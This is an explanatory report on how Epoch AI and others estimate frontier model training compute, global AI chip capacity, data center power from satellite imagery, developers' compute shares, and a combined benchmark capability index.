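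The two central figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of four, a large but not unprecedented error for the benchmark method. The error probably arose because the method treats a low score as a sign of a small training run, and GPT-4.5 seems to have been a large run with mediocre results. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. The hardware estimate deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

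### GPT-5: an unknown amount of reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's pre-training compute from the model's likely size and amount of training data, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It then added an estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. OpenAI hadn't said how much reinforcement learning it did, so Epoch AI assumed that this took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training. The median estimate for the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

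The total depends heavily on the assumed share, rising from 1.1 times the pre-training compute at 10% to three times at 200%. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 45%, so a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. With pre-training fixed at that level, the total could be between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The pre-training figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that figure by processing about 58 trillion tokens.

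Epoch AI doesn't infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because these models also use extra computation while answering and so may not follow the usual relationship between training compute and scores.

Even so, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This is reasonable given the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, because the two models' ranges overlap only if GPT-4.5 is near its minimum and GPT-5 is near its maximum. But if the benchmark estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, the two models used almost the same amount of compute.

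### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

Each numbered GPT before GPT-5 used around 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's break from this pattern to a change in what developers could gain from extra compute.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far less expensive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million, which lowers the total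 from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and get something better still. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a supply of good tasks, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to attempt each task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

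OpenAI also had too few spare chips for the next hundredfold increase in training compute. That would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, which Josh You told Transformer would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, and the company needed many of those to serve users and run experiments. He said committing half of them to the run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

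Outsiders inferred this part of the explanation, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it. Either the chip shortage or the low compute needs of post-training would have been enough to produce a smaller GPT-5. Both causes were temporary, so both suggest that the next model will be larger.

### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Expanding post-training had at first added little to total compute because it started so small. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training run that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. From then on, tripling post-training would require doubling total training compute, and later nearly tripling it. Epoch AI therefore thought the rapid growth could last little more than a year,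 while OpenAI's new data centers would make much larger runs possible. It noted that the prediction could fail if good training text or reinforcement-learning tasks ran short.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's figures. In December 2026 that was the highest estimate in the database, replacing Grok 4's. It is about 19 times the median estimate for GPT-5. It is also above the whole range estimated from hardware for GPT-4.5, and 3.7 times the centre of that range.

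The forecast seems to have been right, but it has only been checked against another estimate. Epoch AI produced all three numbers, and a mistake in its usual assumptions could affect more than one of them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's own statement that Astra was its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, OpenAI has confirmed that Astra used more than GPT-4.5, whatever the exact figures are.

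The size of the run is less certain. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the run used about 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell systems. The headline and OpenAI's account make clear that this number refers to individual GPUs, although the article's text describes them as server racks. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold over seven million. A Blackwell GPU of this kind has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 109 days. This would take 87 days at 50% utilization and 145 days at 30%. These are ordinary lengths for a large training run, so the estimate is plausible. But OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, and "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit.

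Epoch AI also expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend, but the evidence for this is weaker. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by about 11 in the roughly 18 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra, but the estimated increase is 3.7-fold. Compute grew 19-fold in the 13 months after GPT-5, far above the trend, but only because GPT-5 was unusually small. The longer comparison with GPT-4 is probably the fairest. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training compute of OpenAI's flagship grew 45-fold in three and a half years, or about 3× a year. Under the old pattern of 100× per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.

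Josh You made a more specific prediction in Transformer, that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra's estimated total is 6% below that threshold, but the estimate's error is likely at least tens of percent, so the true total could be above or below it.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute leaves out a lot of computing that developers do before the final run, when they test ideas on small models, generate data, and train models that they never release. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller final run, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development (R&D) compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who looked only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on compute in 2025.

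The breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best evidence of how much the usual measure misses. Press reports of documents shown to investors listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute, which was "amortized", or spread in the accounts over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of that total.

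GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that tenth. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the ranges for its cluster and duration imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a central estimate near $390 million. The main finding holds across this range, since even $1.2 billion would be only 24% of $5 billion. The accounting assumption matters less. Spreading the research cost over four years instead of two would lower the share from about 10% to 7%, and not spreading it would raise the share to 12%. Another weakness is that the investor documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

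OpenAI might have been unusual, so Epoch AI looked for other companies. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models the two companies had released.

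| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The evidence is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their R&D spending on final runs, as they might because they can copy what worked for the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo, a poorly documented family of video models. Excluding Hailuo from the final runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

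The table shows shares of spending, which probably differ from shares of operations. A dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because experiments fail, have to be run in sequence and leave chips idle. Final runs therefore probably make up more than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D operations, though Denain and Wu don't estimate how much more.

Synthetic data (training material that another model writes) raises a harder problem because it isn't obvious where one model's training ends. A developer might train a very large model, use it to write exercises and worked answers, and train a small model on them. The small model may take little compute to train, but it couldn't have reached the same quality without the large one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Including all of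 it would be odd if the large model also served millions of customers, but leaving it out would make the small model look far more efficient than it was.

Distillation has the same effect, and the larger model may belong to another company. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. None of the compute behind Claude appears in MiniMax's accounts. Developers occasionally rule the problem out, as when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. What counts as Astra's training compute is less clear, because OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant part in supervising its training but hasn't said how much compute they used.

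### Missing figures and the case for disclosure

Our World in Data finds that about half of the 1,102 notable models in its copy of Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence from that group may reflect a lack of information more than a lack of compute.

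The gap has grown partly because analysts can't infer compute from the benchmark scores of reasoning models, which now include most of the leading models. Even for other recent models, better training methods make such estimates too high, which is why Epoch AI didn't estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro. In the same review, it identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and another 22 that it couldn't confidently place below it. A regulator relying on public evidence wouldn't know whether the rule covered 33 models or as many as 55.

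In December 2026 Our World in Data called for companies to be required to publish how much compute they use to train their models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues that the public needs this figure to tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, power stations and planning permission, which take years to build or obtain. Better methods face no such limits, so if they are the main cause of progress, AI could improve very quickly and leave governments little time to react. Existing estimates can't settle the question because some are wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

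The proposal is attractive mainly because it would be easy to carry out. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already track training compute for regulators and could publish it the same day. Reporting on security incidents or safety tests, by contrast, would require new systems. Ritchie also notes that none of the leading models on Our World in Data's timeline has a compute figure from its developer, and that almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the public should know more about what their companies are doing.

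Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. He added that an operation on an A100, a chip from 2020, isn't equivalent to one on Nvidia's newest systems. The first point is correct, but the differences in counting are small compared with the present uncertainty. Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of two changes the total by a factor of two, and a reporting rule could specify which to use. Newer chips are faster partly because they use less precise numbers, so a company would need to state the number format along with the total.

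Disagreement over what counts as training is a more serious obstacle. A company that reported only its final run could leave out nine-tenths of its R&D spending and any larger model that supplied the data, and still comply with a loosely written rule. Its figure would make its methods look better than they were, and Our World in Data wants to use these figures to measure how good the methods are. Separate totals for pre-training, post-training, data generation and experiments would help much more. They would also be harder to agree on, because companies run many experiments for several models at once and would have to decide how to divide them among the models.

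## Counting chips and data centers from outside

A company can keep a training run secret, but its chips come from suppliers that report their revenue, and the chips run in buildings that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses the suppliers' accounts to estimate how much AI computing capacity the world has bought. It uses images, permits and company statements to estimate how much of that capacity is at particular sites.

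### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's quarterly accounts, which split data center revenue into computing and networking. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. Analysts assume that 95 to 99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by chip type, so the analysts divide the revenue using what executives say when they present the results. For the quarter ending January 2025, the figure for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips was $11 billion. Nvidia doesn't publish what its customers pay, either. From press reports and industry analysts, Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, the main Blackwell product at the time, with a central value of about $37,000. That gives:

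$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

The two ends of the price range give 333,000 and 262,000 chips. About two-thirds of that fiscal quarter fell in the last three months of 2024, so roughly 198,000 chips belong to that calendar quarter. Epoch AI lists 201,198. Its full model is a Monte Carlo simulation that varies the revenue shares and prices together, but the main step is still dividing revenue by price.

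Google's TPU chips take more steps to count because Google buys them from its design partner, Broadcom, and neither company reports the number. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip and networking revenue in 2025. Custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably accounted for around $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, analysts add up the cost of making it and allow for Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500.

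In the final step, analysts convert each chip type into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
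| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $15,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,000 |

The last two prices are what Google and Amazon pay for chips they design themselves, so they don't include a profit like Nvidia's. The product mix also matters, because a billion dollars of sales is 40,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s but about 68,000 if they are GB200s. Counting chips alone would miss changes in the mix. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled.

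### How well the chip counts have held up

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% too low, is the better guide to the method's accuracy, because the analysts had raised their price estimates partly to fit Huang's Hopper figure.

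The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much less accurate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI put the total at 2.5 million chips. In late January, Epoch was still relatively confident that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million, according to a note in the database. On 5 February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million.

Amazon doesn't report quarterly revenue for these chips, so the analysts had relied on data centers. They estimated that two sites built for Anthropic held about 1.03 million Trainium2s. They also guessed that those sites had 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. Dividing 1.03 million by the low ends of both ranges (0.7 × 0.6) gives a total of about 2.5 million, and dividing by the high ends (0.85 × 0.9) gives about 1.35 million. The estimates were consistent with the correct total only if both shares were near their maximum. Epoch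 AI now uses Amazon's figure.

### From cooling equipment to computing power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers relies heavily on cooling. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and at most large AI sites the equipment that removes it is outside the building or on the roof. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

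IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum draw of the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power capacity of the whole facility.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that the towers provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW by the industry's standard rule.

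Most sites have no such permit to compare with. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but the analysts had adjusted the model using those same values. They expect a typical estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, so the model doesn't cover them.

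Permits for backup generators separately indicate a site's planned power and often its number of buildings. Analysts date construction from repeated satellite images, which show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Free, low-resolution images are good enough for this, but counting cooling fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips a site uses, analysts assume it has the chips the company was buying about a quarter earlier. They estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs. If they guess the wrong chip type, their estimate of computing capacity will be wrong even when the power estimate is right.

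The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can repeat Epoch's arithmetic more easily than they can repeat how it identifies the equipment.

### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In November 2026 it was the largest known AI data center, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

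TechSpot reports that Epoch AI based its first estimate partly on Musk's statement that 110,000 GB200s were running. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 278,000 H100s, close to the 280,000 that Epoch AI lists for October 2025. By April 2026 its estimate had doubled to 560,000, equivalent to about 220,000 GB200s.

The next evidence was a filing that the company made before selling shares to the public. It described an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI's assumptions about server power reproduce its published figures almost exactly:

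- 220,000 GB200s at 1,833 watts each need 403 MW.
- 220,000 GB300s at 1,944 watts each need 428 MW, for a total of 831 MW.
- Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 947 MW of IT power.
- All 440,000 chips, at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, come to 1.11 million.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, gives 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

A plan in a filing doesn't prove that anyone installed the chips, so Epoch AI checked the site itself. In June it estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both figures exceeded its 830 MW estimate for the servers, and it concluded that the expansion had gone ahead. This comparison is slightly generous because it counts only the servers. The full IT load is 946 MW, 11% more than the estimated cooling could support, though that gap is well within the cooling model's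 error.

By November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for the site's IT power to 1,246 MW. If the extra 300 MW went to GB300s, it would run about 135,000 of them and add 340,000 H100-equivalents. The total would then be about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, which rounds to the published 1.5 million.

Most of the precision in this estimate comes from the company's own chip counts. The images mainly show whether those counts are plausible, and sometimes they aren't. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* describes an earlier case in which Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 MW of cooling.

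Adding up individual sites doesn't yet give a world total, so the total has to come from chip sales. The data center database began with 13 American sites and about 15% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its estimated coverage was 46% in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

### Total capacity and new capacity

Epoch AI reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, and that the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Total capacity is a stock, and quarterly sales are a flow that adds to it.

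A stock can grow faster than the flow that feeds it. Suppose the world has 10 units of capacity, of which it bought 9.2 in the past year, and sales then grow 2.5× a year:

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | Total at year's end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 23 | 2.5× | 33 | 3.3× |
| 2 | 57.5 | 2.5× | 90.5 | 2.7× |
| 3 | 143.8 | 2.5× | 234.3 | 2.6× |

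In year 1, sales are more than twice the existing total, so the total more than triples. Its growth rate then falls each year toward that of sales. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while additions grew 2.7×.

Another, simpler reason the two published rates differ is that they cover different periods. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the analysts fitted the 3.3× trend to quarterly sales as well. It is therefore also a flow rate, but over a longer period that includes the sixfold growth of 2023. Calling it growth in total capacity is imprecise, because sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth.

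Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they use the growth rate of annual sales or of the cumulative total. The world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5× in 2026, the cumulative total will be about 53 million at the end of the year. Two more years of 2.5× sales growth would bring it to about 340 million by the end of 2028. If the total itself grew 3.3× a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 580 million by the same date.

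The lower forecast is more plausible because the higher one would require a very large increase in spending. Chip performance per dollar has been growing 1.49× a year, so for sales to grow 2.5× a year, spending on chips has to rise about 68% a year, or 2.8-fold by 2028. That is close to the 70% annual growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. For the total to grow 3.3× in both years, spending on chips would have to rise about 5.5-fold by 2028, and AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

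The 2.5× growth rate may not last. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Who uses the chips

Five cloud and technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. To find out how much the leading AI developers used, analysts have to estimate how much capacity those developers rented or received from their parent companies. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

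| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | Share of operating world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 4% |
| **All five** | **6.1 million** | **38%** |

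The world total is based on the assumption that chips start running about three months after they are sold. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' share would be about half. The actual effect would be smaller, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used less than half. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts likely account for much of the rest.

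The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% lower than the estimate from power capacity.

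The DeepMind estimate involves much more guesswork. Google said that about half its machine learning capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which would make DeepMind's overall share 46%. Epoch AI calls its estimate of how Meta divides its chips "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to take a larger share. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing, three times as much as in 2025. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A month later it rented all of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site of its competitor SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents. Investors also committed $34.5 billion of debt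 to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic to lease, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Much of this capacity will arrive over several years, so the contracts don't show how much Anthropic had in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their capacity during the year while the world's tripled, their combined share would rise from 18% to about 24%. At those rates it would pass 80% in a little over five years, and the two companies could then no longer grow faster than the chip supply.

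### Checking the estimates against Anthropic's filing

Before Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, outsiders relied on press reports of its spending, which put its computing bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. An Epoch AI analysis published later that November gives $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion.

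Steady growth between those two figures would be about 4.2× a year, which would put spending at $1.8 billion in 2024 and $7.8 billion in 2025. The press figures are 36% above and 13% below those values, so they roughly fit that trend. This is only a loose check, since real spending needn't grow smoothly.

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing, yet according to an OpenAI memo to investors, it had about three-quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Both can be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Its quarterly spending is consistent with that, reportedly averaging $1.7 billion in 2025 and rising to around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At $1.30 per H100-equivalent per hour, a typical price for a long contract in 2025, $3 billion a quarter would rent about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, which is close to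 Epoch AI's power-based estimate of 1.19 million for the end of 2025.

The third-quarter figure allows a similar test. Rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, so a reasonable range is $1.30 to $2.00 an hour. At those prices, $40 billion a year would rent 2.3 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's capacity had quadrupled annually from 1.19 million, it would have reached about 2.8 million by the middle of the quarter. That is within the estimate, which is encouraging, but the price range is wide and the spending total includes infrastructure as well as computing. Analysts can check an estimate of spending against a company's accounts, but they still need a rental price to convert spending into a number of chips.

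### Prices, hidden chips and the choice of unit

Undisclosed prices are the main weakness of the sales estimates, because any error in the price causes a similar error in the estimated number of chips. One research firm puts the TPUv7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI uses $12,000. For the same revenue, the lower price would mean 50% more chips. Large customers also negotiate discounts that outsiders rarely learn about.

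Smuggling has little effect on the world total, since Nvidia's revenue includes a chip wherever it ends up, but it does affect estimates of who has the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China. Smugglers avoid declaring the real destination, so customs records probably understate China's share and overstate the shares of countries the chips pass through.

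Idle chips complicate any estimate of use. Some are waiting for installation, and others are in working data centers that aren't fully busy. Epoch AI says that data centers draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. H100-equivalents measure what the chips could do at peak speed, so they don't show how much computing took place.

The choice of unit can matter even more than these errors. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have similar peak speeds, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. The extra memory is valuable for inference (running a finished model for users). To generate each new word, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Large models also run on many chips at once, and those chips have to exchange data quickly.

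Epoch AI's newer index for inference includes memory and communication between chips, which is why it shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold a year while 8-bit operations grow 2.6-fold. Over two years, the first rate would multiply capacity by 21 and the second by 7. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon if trends continue, particularly for agents that work through long documents and histories. An analyst who measured supply only in H100-equivalents would expect that shortage too early.

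## One capability score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which chip counts don't, but any single benchmark is useful only for a while. On GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, Meta's small Llama 2-7B scored 17%. The first version of GPT-4 scored 92%, which left later models almost no room to improve. On OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder test of competition mathematics, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. That test separates GPT-5 from GPT-4, but it doesn't separate GPT-4 from Google's weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also scored 1%.

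Epoch AI, which collected these scores, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tracking a longer trend therefore requires combining several benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index uses a formula from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

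- C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning problems that a model must solve by writing code, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

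| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near its difficulty level, but the frontier passes through its useful range almost three times as fast.

The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and that three models have these scores:

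| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% |
| Newer model | not tested | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α. The middle model's capability is therefore ln(4) ÷ 0.1 = 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. By the same calculation, it is 13.9 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 27.7 points harder than the easy one. The older model is level with the easy benchmark and the newer model with the hard one, so the newer model is 27.7 points more capable.

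This comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If that model were unusually good at the hard benchmark's subject and scored 35% on it, the gap between the other two would shrink to 20.1 points, even with their scores unchanged.

Real data contain many such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has about seven scores on average, and only a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark have one. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, 255 numbers in all, that best reproduce the real scores. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so if the capability estimates rise steadily over time, that isn't because the analysts assumed they would.

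### Two fixed points

Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, because only the difference between the two matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predictions the same. The analysts therefore have to choose two values to fix the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

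The difference between two scores is therefore meaningful, even though a score of 160 means nothing by itself. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds of success (the benchmark score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by e⁰·⁸, or about 2.2, whatever the model's starting score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the same gain multiplies the odds by about 8.

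The first version of the index found a single best value for each quantity. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates all the quantities together, gives a range of plausible values for each, and allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its capability. In data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI sets the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

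Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, and it warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Comparing scores published on different dates can therefore introduce small errors.

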